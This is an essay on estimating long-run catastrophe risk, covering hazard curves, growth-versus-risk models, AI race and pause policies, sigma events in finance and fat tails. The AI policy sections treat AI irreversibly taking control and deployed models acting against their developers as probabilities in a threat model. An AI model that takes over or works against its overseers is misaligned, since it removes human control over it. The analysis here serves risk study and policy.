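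Low spending doesn't by itself show that governments are failing, because the planner in the basic model spends nothing for about the next 25 years. In a variant where the first safety measures are extremely effective, the planner spends a little from the start. However, Shulman and Thornley argue that existing policy falls far short of what even a conventional weighting of the future would justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that faster growth could make survival less likely if policy failures are severe and lasting enough.

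Rivalry is the most serious of these failures, because wealth may not fix it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the original paper, one critic pointed out that states spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. That fear can persist however much their citizens consume, and a richer country can afford more weapons as well as more safety. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons to avoid falling behind each other.

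*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft with two models of competition, is less pessimistic. If racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually become rich enough to stop. Before that, they may invest less in safety than a single planner would. Trust between them helps, and so does a large lead, because the leader can take full precautions and still win. Whether wealth makes the world safer may therefore depend on whether the competitors become rich enough to stop racing before the dangerous years arrive.

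### The shape of the curve

Nobody can observe how the hazard will change over the next thousand years, and small differences in the assumed pattern have large effects on the chance of survival. The table compares three hazards that all give a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first century. One stays constant, one falls to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting level in the following centuries, and one halves every century.

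| Hazard after the first century | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over 100,000 years | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 65% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| Falls in proportion to 1/t | 27% | 55% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 19% | 19% | 19% |

Perfect knowledge of the risk for this century would not tell anyone which row was right.

In a 2026 analysis, Sepulveda-Jimenez used more elaborate models to estimate the probability that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and found the same problem. One model assumed a time of perils, another had civilisation pass through phases with competing dangers, and a third made the hazard depend on the growth of technological capability and the quality of governance. All of them used Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound for natural extinction and took account of forecasters' estimates of extinction risk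 by 2100.

The median estimates ranged from about 1% to 49%. The choice of model produced almost all of that spread, which was wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term existential risk mostly reflects what the modeller assumed about the hazard's shape. The lowest estimate, though, is for a "post-alignment" world, presumably one where people have already learned to make AI safe. Part of the spread may therefore come from assuming that one of the largest dangers has passed.

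## Is each new technology another pull of the trigger?

The cumulative risk from nuclear arsenals grows the longer they exist. In another version of the Russian roulette argument, the risk grows with the number of inventions. If each major new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation, then 1,000 of them carry a cumulative risk of 63%, whether people invent them in a century or in ten thousand years. Slower progress would only postpone the danger. Civilisation has a chance of lasting forever only if people eventually stop inventing, or make new inventions safer quickly enough for the total hazard to stay finite.

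### When should a society stop playing?

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) proposes a "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth. Nearly every new idea makes people richer, but there is a tiny chance that one will kill a large share of them. Jones asks whether such a society should keep making discoveries forever or eventually decide that it is rich enough.

In his simplest model, each generation chooses how fast its economy will grow. Growing a little faster gives people more to consume but raises their risk of death. They should speed up until the gain from growing a little faster equals the loss.

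Suppose that every 1% of growth brings a 0.1% chance of death. People who value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption should accept the extra growth, because it is worth 1% of a year's consumption and the extra risk is equivalent to losing 0.6%. If they valued a year of life at twelve times their yearly consumption, the risk would be equivalent to losing 1.2%, and they should refuse. The break-even point is ten times yearly consumption.

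Whether a society ever reaches that point depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1 or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption as people grow richer. In Jones's example, someone who already has sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack gains little by having it for breakfast too, and would do better to buy extra days of life. Growth and the risk therefore both fall to zero. The cumulative hazard is finite, so a society that has avoided catastrophe by then can last forever.

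If γ is below 1, people may never become rich enough to stop risking death for more growth. With a γ of one half and the same trade-off between growth and death, each generation chooses to become five times richer than the last and accepts a 33% risk of death. If that risk is of a single disaster that kills everyone, the chance of surviving ten generations is under 2%. Catastrophe is eventually certain, even though each generation makes the best choice for itself.

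The risk could also fall on each person separately, as it did with lead paint and asbestos. The same equations then describe a steady toll of deaths in a society that survives. Most dangerous inventions so far have been like this. Manufacturers put radium in medicinal drinks and makeup before anyone understood how it affected the body, and people later stopped using it in them.

Jones then presents a richer model in which scientists can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives, such as vaccines and seat belts. In this model, concern for safety might slow growth from 4% a year to 1%, but it never stops growth. Society can keep inventing if it shifts toward ideas that save lives. However, both models assume that people know how much danger comes with growth, which is hardest to know for inventions that don't exist yet.

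### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, but it cannot un-invent a technology.

Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and a large industry. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s could not have ruled this out before doing the research, and if they had found such a method, they could not have made the world forget it.

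If the urn holds a fixed number of balls and exactly one is black, each safe draw makes the next one more dangerous, as in Russian roulette when the player spins the cylinder only once. With 1,000 balls, the risk over the first hundred draws is 10%. If people survive 900 draws, the black ball must be among the last hundred.

But nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. That doubt does not compound with each draw, just as the doubt about whether the bridge can hold a lorry does not compound with each crossing.

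The record of past draws is also hard to use. After 3,000 harmless inventions, the usual 95% upper bound would be about 1 in 1,000 per invention, but applying it requires deciding whether a rifle, its cartridge and its firing pin are one invention or three. The bound also assumes that the next ball comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones. A stone axe could never have ended civilisation, so surviving a million years of stone tools is no evidence about the risk from engineered viruses.

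A deeper problem is that a ball's colour depends on what people have already drawn. A lethal virus is far more dangerous in a world without vaccines or ways to detect it, so the order of invention matters. Researchers also don't draw blindly. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had worked out safety rules. Bostrom's claim allows for this, because he says a black ball destroys civilisation by default, meaning in a world with weak global governance and little power to stop individuals from misusing a technology. He thinks much stronger policing and international control could make some black balls survivable.

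These objections undermine the claim that a fatal invention is inevitable, but they don't show that people will recognise one in time. The biologists could pause because they suspected a danger before they ran the experiments, but the physicists in Bostrom's example learn of the danger only by making the discovery.

### How much risk is very fast growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. He supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but would carry a 1% chance of human extinction for every year of use. In his model, society can use the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the wealth. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to illustrate the trade-off.

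Each additional year of running the AI raises people's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that they lose everything. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. In the United States, a year of life is usually estimated to be worth about $250,000, and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio is now about six. Society should therefore run the AI until the ratio reaches ten.

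With log utility (γ = 1), the ratio rises by only about 0.7 each time consumption doubles. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before people should stop, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The total risk is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024), an account of the research for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as surprised that people with these preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

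With a γ of 2, the value of life rises much faster, and people should stop once they are 57% richer. The last column of the table, calculated from the same utility functions, shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept in return for unlimited wealth.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted | Risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
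| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling and the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum. Unlimited wealth could add only the last seventh, so it would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette carries a risk of 1 in 6, which is above that limit.

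The answer is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the break-even ratio falls from ten to five. People already value life at six times consumption, so they should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. The cut-off is about 1.7% a year, and nobody can measure the risk from AI precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that.

Making the AI safer each year doesn't guarantee a lower cumulative risk if people respond by running it for longer. Under log utility, at a risk of 0.5% a year, people should run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. As the yearly risk shrinks towards zero, the total they should accept rises towards 63%, because they should run the AI for so much longer. With a γ of 2, by contrast, the total never exceeds about 5.5%.

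Jones finds that people with a high γ, who are otherwise cautious, would accept more risk in exchange for longer lives, which they value highly even though they have little use for more money. If AI halved death rates, the total risk they would accept could rise from 4% to 25% or more, according to Gilson.

People would also disagree about when to stop. An extra thousand dollars matters more to the poor, so they have more reason to gamble. Gilson also reports that Jones worries the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. The model has one decision-maker and an AI that stops being dangerous when its owner switches it off, and real AI development may have neither.

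### Russell's charge against the AI companies

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for over 40 years, told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this a total dereliction of duty (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that none can do it alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would replace its chief executive.

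According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Russell told AFP in September that the fear of extinction does not concern current systems, and that he considers human misuse the greater risk for the next year or two. On his view, the cylinder was nearly empty for the early pulls of the trigger, but each more capable generation of AI may add bullets. The safety of past models would then be poor evidence that the next one is safe.

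At the same summit, Russell compared AI with nuclear power. European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and engineers at leading companies have privately told him it is 60% or 70%. He concluded that the industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

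That factor is too large, because even certain extinction would be only 10 million times as likely as a one-in-10-million failure. Russell also compared a total risk with a yearly limit. A 60% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 9% a year, or nearly 900,000 times the nuclear limit. The gap is still enormous if the engineers are roughly right.

Many people doubt that such figures mean anything. The highest estimate in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, puts the chance at 10% to 20% but says anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that the percentages are "absolutely unscientific", though he still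 wants governments to regulate AI.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments have to choose which dangers to spend effort on, and that they rightly ignore some conceivable ones, such as an alien invasion. A guess expressed as a percentage can look like evidence and distort that choice.

The critics are right that no record or tested theory supports an estimate of 10% over 1% or 50%. Their objection applies equally to reassuring numbers, since nobody has measured a risk of one in a million either. It doesn't affect some qualitative claims, including Russell's point that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. It most weakens rules that depend on an accurate estimate.

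### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a rule of that kind in August 2026. One option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a legal limit on the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example 1% a month. Several independent assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. They would estimate its risk for a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates.

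A company that stayed at the limit of 1% a month would have an 11% chance (1 − 0.99^12) of causing a catastrophe within a year. With no shared causes of failure, the yearly risk would be 30% for three such companies and 52% for six. The rule allows this total to grow because it doesn't limit the number of companies. If one common flaw would make all three companies fail together, their combined yearly risk could be as low as 11%.

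The figure comes from a worked example about the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project supposes that this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. It guesses that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or just under 1% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. But regulation would presumably slow development, and if the period stretched to 30 months, the same total would be only about 0.6% a month for each company.

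The AI Futures Project admits that its limit of 1% a month is "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group's limit is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, for an accident that could disempower or kill everyone. It still thinks that even 1% may be extremely hard to achieve when AI is improving very fast.

Assessors could not check their estimates against experience. Under the rule of three (three divided by the length of a clean record), showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 1% a month would take 300 months of operation without a catastrophe. Three companies together would need more than eight years to accumulate that record, but the dangerous period in the example lasts a year and a half. According to the proposal, companies would also press the assessors for low figures, and a hostile government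 could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. Simpler rules, such as minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, are easier to verify but control the risk less directly.

### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Whether slowing down or pausing makes a dangerous technology safer depends on the kind of hazard. Suppose an AI company has to pass through ten levels of capability. Each step up carries a hazard of 2%, and each month spent at any level carries 1%. At one level a month, the hazards add up to 30%, which makes the risk of catastrophe 26%. At half the speed, the steps still contribute 20%, but the months contribute 20% instead of 10%, and the risk rises to 33%. If researchers used the extra time to halve both hazards throughout, the risk would drop to 18%.

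Gan builds his November 2026 model on this trade-off. The hazard in any month is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S), where h is the state hazard of having a model at the current capability level in use, k × speed is the step hazard of training stronger models, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Because e^(−S) multiplies both terms, adding 0.69 to S halves the whole hazard.

During a pause the speed is zero, so the step hazard disappears. The state hazard continues, because the existing model is still running and may still act against its developers' intentions. In Gan's main scenario the two hazards are always equal at full speed, so a pause immediately halves the total hazard. After that, the hazard falls only as fast as safety research improves.

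A pause at the start of the dangerous period therefore adds little risk. The state hazard is then 0.235% a month, and ordinary safety research reduces it by 8.3% every month, so even an endless pause would carry a total risk of only 2.7%. Without any safety progress, the same pause would have a 50% chance of catastrophe within 25 years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Just before the end of the 18-month period, the state hazard has risen to 60% a month. A one-month pause at that point would carry a 44% risk, and an endless pause a 99.9% risk. If the company resumes exactly where it left off, a pause reduces the total risk only if it begins before about month 16. If the company gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, as in one of the AI Futures Project's options, safety research slows and that cut-off comes about a month earlier.

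One of Gan's policies therefore begins with a year of learning, during which the company freezes capability and devotes all its computing power to safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, capability research by then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety. Customers get nothing until the period ends at month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

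This policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The 8% figure is cautious because it is based on safety research being only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. With the main scenario's productivity, the policy reduces the risk to 2%.

Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and his model does not test it. He set the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that regulation could cut the risk to 40%. The fall to 8% follows from those two judgements and the model's other assumptions. Forecasters and AI researchers he cites give lower risks, from 5% to 25%. If full speed carried a 25% risk and both hazards were lower in the same proportion, the learn-first policy would leave a risk of a little under 2%.

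The policy also relies on lessons from early models to protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became obsolete along the way, safety research would have to be more productive than in the main scenario to keep the hazard under Gan's ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario, no policy can keep the hazard under the ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

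A monthly ceiling protects less than it appears to. If three companies stayed at that ceiling for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed without any rule. The learn-first policy does so much better because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines a milder measure that shifts computing power from customers to safety research without delaying anything. It lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with the lower estimate.

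No company has much reason to adopt the slower policy by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for the same commercial prize. Each is more likely to win if it goes faster, and each counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin all three. They finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that held all three to the speed that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. If only one company slows down, the others slow only partway.

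This supports Russell's claim that the companies cannot disarm one at a time, though Gan set the strength of competition in his model to reproduce the 18-month race. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

In all three papers, Gan counts the danger only until AI surpasses the top human experts. He assumes that nobody has to pull the trigger again after that, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the hazard instead stayed at his ceiling for all three companies after they passed that point, the risk over the following year alone would be 45%.

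## How misleading is it to call a disaster a four-sigma event?

According to the black swan argument, anyone who relies on a bell curve will badly underestimate the probability of extreme disasters. The error grows as the events become more extreme. A bell curve can be about right for a two-sigma event, but its estimate for a four-sigma event can easily be too low by a factor of a hundred. For the 25-sigma events that a bank reported in 2007, the bell curve estimate was absurdly low.

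### From sigmas to a probability

A sigma count is only a distance from the average. If a fund breaks even on an average day and its daily results have a standard deviation of 1%, a 4% loss is a four-sigma loss. To turn that distance into a probability, someone has to assume a shape for the distribution and find the share of it that lies further out. People who quote sigmas nearly always assume a bell curve. About 1 in 31,600 of its values lie more than four sigmas below the average, so with 250 trading days a year the fund should lose that much once in about 126 years. (The chance doubles if gains of the same size also count.)

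Student's t distribution looks like a bell curve with fatter tails, and a setting called the degrees of freedom controls how fat they are. With three degrees of freedom, and the same standard deviation as the bell curve, the chance of a loss of more than k sigmas is

1/2 − (1/π) × [k/(1 + k²) + arctan k].

When k is 4, that is about 0.31%, or 1 in 324. The fund should then expect such a loss every 16 months, nearly a hundred times as often as on the bell curve.

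| Size of loss | Chance on a bell curve | Chance on the fat-tailed curve | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigmas | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 | 0.9 |
| 3 sigmas | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 | 5 |
| 4 sigmas | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 324 | 97 |
| 5 sigmas | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 618 | 5,600 |
| 10 sigmas | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 4,770 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 25 sigmas | 1 in 3 × 10^137 | 1 in 74,000 | 4 × 10^132 |

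The curves nearly agree at two sigmas, so it is hard to tell from a few ordinary bad days which is right. Further out, the bell curve's chance of a loss of at least k sigmas shrinks roughly as e^(−k²/2). Because k is squared, each extra sigma cuts the chance by a larger factor than the one before. On the fat-tailed curve, the chance shrinks roughly as 1/k³, so a ten-sigma loss is only about eight times rarer than a five-sigma loss.

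A sigma count puts only a loose limit on an event's probability unless we also assume a shape for the distribution. The mathematician John D. Cook notes in *Six sigma events* that the chance of a six-sigma event can be as high as about 1 in 36 for some distributions. The general limit for an event at least k sigmas from the mean is 1/k², which is 1 in 16 for four sigmas.

### Goldman Sachs in August 2007

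By August 2007, a leading Goldman Sachs fund had lost 27% of its value that year. David Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean an event expected once in 100,000 years.

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare large losses would be if they followed a bell curve. A six-sigma loss would occur on one trading day in about 4 million years, an eight-sigma loss less than once in the history of the universe, and a 25-sigma loss once in about 1.3 × 10^135 years. The paper compares the chance of a 25-sigma loss to that of winning a lottery 21 or 22 times in a row, at odds of 1 in 2.5 million each time.

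They suggested that the bankers were either extremely unlucky or incompetent. A footnote dismissed fat tails as a defence, arguing that a chance that small would still be negligible if it were 10^100 times larger. It invited anyone who disagreed to do the calculation. But on the fat-tailed curve in the table, a 25-sigma loss happens about once in 295 years, which is rare but believable.

Fat tails alone don't explain several such days in a row, however. If the days were independent, even that curve would produce two 25-sigma losses on consecutive days only about once in 22 million years, so the losses must have been connected.

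Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, inferred that at least one large fund had been forced to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and that this moved prices against other funds with the same positions, which then sold too. They couldn't see the funds' accounts, so they simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing shares and bet against the winners. It lost 6.85% over three days and then gained 5.92% on the fourth. The evidence is indirect, but a sudden rebound is what one would expect once forced selling stops.

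Their figures also show how much a sigma count depends on the period used to measure sigma. The rebound was an 11.4-sigma gain based on the strategy's daily standard deviation in 2006, which was 0.52%. It would be a 3.5-sigma gain based on the 2000 figure of 1.68%.

In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a speech he gave as a Bank of England official, Haldane (2009) said a simpler explanation than bad luck was that "the model was wrong". Banks had fitted their models to an unusually calm decade, which included none of the three worst months in the history of British shares, two in 1720 and one in 1987. By the standards of that decade, those months would be 12.7-, 6.9- and 6.5-sigma events.

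Goldman Sachs repeated the mistake in 2015, when Switzerland's central bank stopped pegging the franc to the euro and the currency jumped by about 30%. Viniar's successor called it a move of more than 20 standard deviations. The financial journalist Antony Currie (2015), in *Fat-tailed statements*, pointed out that this figure was based on the roughly three years of the peg, and that the franc had been far more volatile before. Like Taleb's turkey, the bank judged the risk from a period when someone else was keeping conditions stable.

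### When an event counts against the model

Suppose a trader is 99% sure that a fund's losses follow the bell curve and gives the fat-tailed curve a 1% chance. The next day, the fund has a loss of more than four sigmas. A loss that large is 97 times as likely on the fat-tailed curve as on the bell curve. This almost cancels the trader's initial odds of 99 to 1, so the trader should now consider the two curves about equally likely. After a loss of more than ten sigmas, even someone who began with odds of a million to one in favour of the bell curve should end with odds of about 27 trillion to one against it.

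*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies this reasoning to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners blamed a ten-sigma event. Taleb calls his test "Wittgenstein's ruler", because someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may learn more about the ruler than the table. The partners took the ten-sigma figure as a measure of their bad luck, but it showed that their model was wrong.

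The alternative to a bell curve can be mild. Cook uses a Student's t curve with ten degrees of freedom, which is hard to tell from a bell curve by eye. Someone who gave the t curve only a 1% chance of being right and then saw a six-sigma event should favour it over the bell curve by 272 to 1.

Taleb's rule of thumb is to reject the bell curve after any event beyond four or five sigmas. At four sigmas that is too hasty, because days without such a loss are also evidence. Over 30 years, or about 7,500 trading days, the bell curve predicts an average of 0.24 four-sigma losses, while the fat-tailed curve in the table predicts 23. A record with exactly one such loss would strongly favour the bell curve over the fat-tailed one. But a 25-sigma loss would be implausible under the bell curve over any realistic number of trading days.

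Rejecting one model doesn't show which other model is right. The tails may be fat, sigma may be too small because it was estimated from a calm period, or many traders may have been making the same bet, as in August 2007. Each explanation implies a different chance of another disaster.

### A one-in-a-billion estimate that might be wrong

The same reasoning applies to a disaster that hasn't happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also has to include the possibility that it is flawed:

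P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, while the case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

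A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

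Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven in New York could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the chance of this below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that at least one step was wrong.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument for its safety ignored observation selection. Their corrected bound on the risk was one in a trillion a year, lower than the original, so a safety argument can be flawed and still reach a sound conclusion.

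A very small probability can also mislead if it isn't the probability of the disaster itself. Another argument for the Brookhaven collider's safety was that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. If the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, similar collisions should have produced about 10,000 dangerous particles on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000). The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this rules out only a high risk. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous particles on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

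*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider creating a disastrous black hole at less than 10^−40. Nobody can be that sure of an argument about untested physics. A second, independent argument is more reassuring than a smaller estimate from a single argument. The collider's defenders argued that such black holes would evaporate, and also that if they didn't, those created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the earlier example, that would reduce the risk from flawed reasoning from one in a million to one in a billion.

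This doubt doesn't compound, like the doubt about whether the bridge is too weak for a lorry. The possible flaw adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the total risk, however many times the experiment in the example runs.

### How much risk does doubt add?

Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed report can overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it. But when an estimate is as low as one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the report should raise the estimate. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate close to 100%, and it should hardly change one of 10%. The correction therefore matters little for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the probabilities of disaster that people put forward are far from tiny.

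A more serious difficulty is that doubt about the argument doesn't determine how large the risk is. The total depends almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which nobody has measured and which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest part to estimate. In their example, that chance was 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in a million instead, the total would be only 2 in a billion, and if it were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 10,000.

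They think the burden of proof lies with the people running the experiment. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They see no good reason to assume it is that low. A physicist could reply that most flaws in an argument about black holes would leave the Earth safe, as the one at Brookhaven did, but this reply also rests on judgement.

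Doubt about a model matters when there is already some specific reason to suspect danger. Without that condition, this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

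### Errors about errors

Taleb (2011) argues in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* that uncertainty about sigma can create fat tails even if the underlying process follows a bell curve. Suppose a flood wall fails if the water rises 6 metres above its average level, and engineers estimate sigma at 1.5 metres. Failure is then a four-sigma event, with a chance of 1 in 31,600. But suppose the true sigma is equally likely to be 20% lower or 20% higher than their estimate. If it is 1.2 metres, failure is a five-sigma event, with a chance of 1 in 3.5 million. If it is 1.8 metres, failure is a 3.3-sigma event, with a chance of about 1 in 2,300. The average chance is about 1 in 4,700, nearly seven times the original figure.

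Errors in estimating sigma don't cancel out, because overestimating it can overstate the probability of a four-sigma event by at most 1 in 31,600, whereas underestimating it can understate the probability by much more. These errors matter more for events further from the mean. In his 2011 testimony to the US Congress, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, Taleb warned that small errors could understate the chance of a 12-sigma event by close to a trillion times. On a bell curve, that takes an error of about 27% in sigma, which is not small but is quite possible when the data come from a calm period.

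The 20% error is also an estimate, so it could be wrong, and so could the estimate of its error. Taleb calculates that five layers of 10% error make a five-sigma event 146 times as likely and a ten-sigma event about a trillion times as likely. If the layers continue forever and the errors never shrink, the variance (sigma squared) becomes infinite, even if each error is a fraction of 1%.

The result is much milder if the errors do shrink. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, consider a first error of 20%, with each later one 10% smaller than the last. The variance then rises by only 23%, though the tails are still fatter than a bell curve's. Taleb believes that the errors in forecasts generally don't shrink. He may be right about financial markets, but he gives no measurements of the higher layers, which determine whether the correction is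 mild or infinite.

Taleb and Cirillo also overstate what follows from uncertainty. They argue that if someone estimates an event's probability at exactly zero, with an error of 1%, the true probability must be at least 1%. But it could still be zero, and if zero and 1% were equally likely, the average would be half a percent. Taleb is more careful in an earlier paper, where he claims only that uncertainty raises the expected value of a rare event's probability, not that the true probability is necessarily higher than the estimate. Even that increase depends on the assumed error. If the flood engineers' estimate of sigma were off by 10% instead of 20%, the chance of failure would be only 2.3 times the original figure. We need data to find out how fat the tails of real disasters are.

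### Why a sigma count means little for extinction

Floods and daily losses vary in size, so it makes sense to ask how far one lies from the average, but extinction either happens or doesn't. We can still calculate a standard deviation by counting a year with extinction as 1 and a year without it as 0. If the yearly chance is p, a year with extinction lies √((1 − p)/p) sigmas above the average.

An event with a chance of 1 in 17 is therefore exactly four sigmas out. At Hellman's assumed rate of 1 in 500 a year, a third world war would be a 22-sigma event. Cook's *Table of normal tail probabilities* gives a one-sided chance of about 1 in 7 × 10^106 for 22 sigmas. Using the normal distribution would thus make a 15% risk over a lifetime look like practically nothing, even though the war would be just as likely as before.

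Counting deaths instead would let us assign extinction a size, but nobody could learn the standard deviation from past disasters, since none of them caused human extinction. If the tail is fat enough, the true standard deviation is infinite, yet any sample of deaths would still give a finite figure, which would tend to jump whenever a disaster with a record death toll was added.

Someone might call extinction a four-sigma event as shorthand for a probability of 1 in 31,600, but the phrase doesn't specify the period that probability covers. A risk of 1 in 31,600 per year adds up to about 0.3% over a century, while the same risk per day adds up to about 69%.

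## Do wars, pandemics and other disasters really have fat tails?

The Second World War killed about 16.6 million people in battle, roughly 2,100 times as many as the median war between states since 1823. The tallest man on record was only about 1.6 times as tall as the average American. Deaths in wars and epidemics have much fatter tails than height does. Researchers disagree about how far those tails continue beyond the largest recorded disasters, and any estimate of extinction risk based on past disasters depends on the answer.

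### How a power law works

In a power law, the chance that a disaster kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest disaster the law covers and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly larger disasters become rare. If α is 1, a disaster ten times larger is ten times rarer. If α is 2, it is a hundred times rarer. A smaller α therefore means a fatter tail. (Some papers report α + 1 and others report 1/α, so the figures below are converted to α.)

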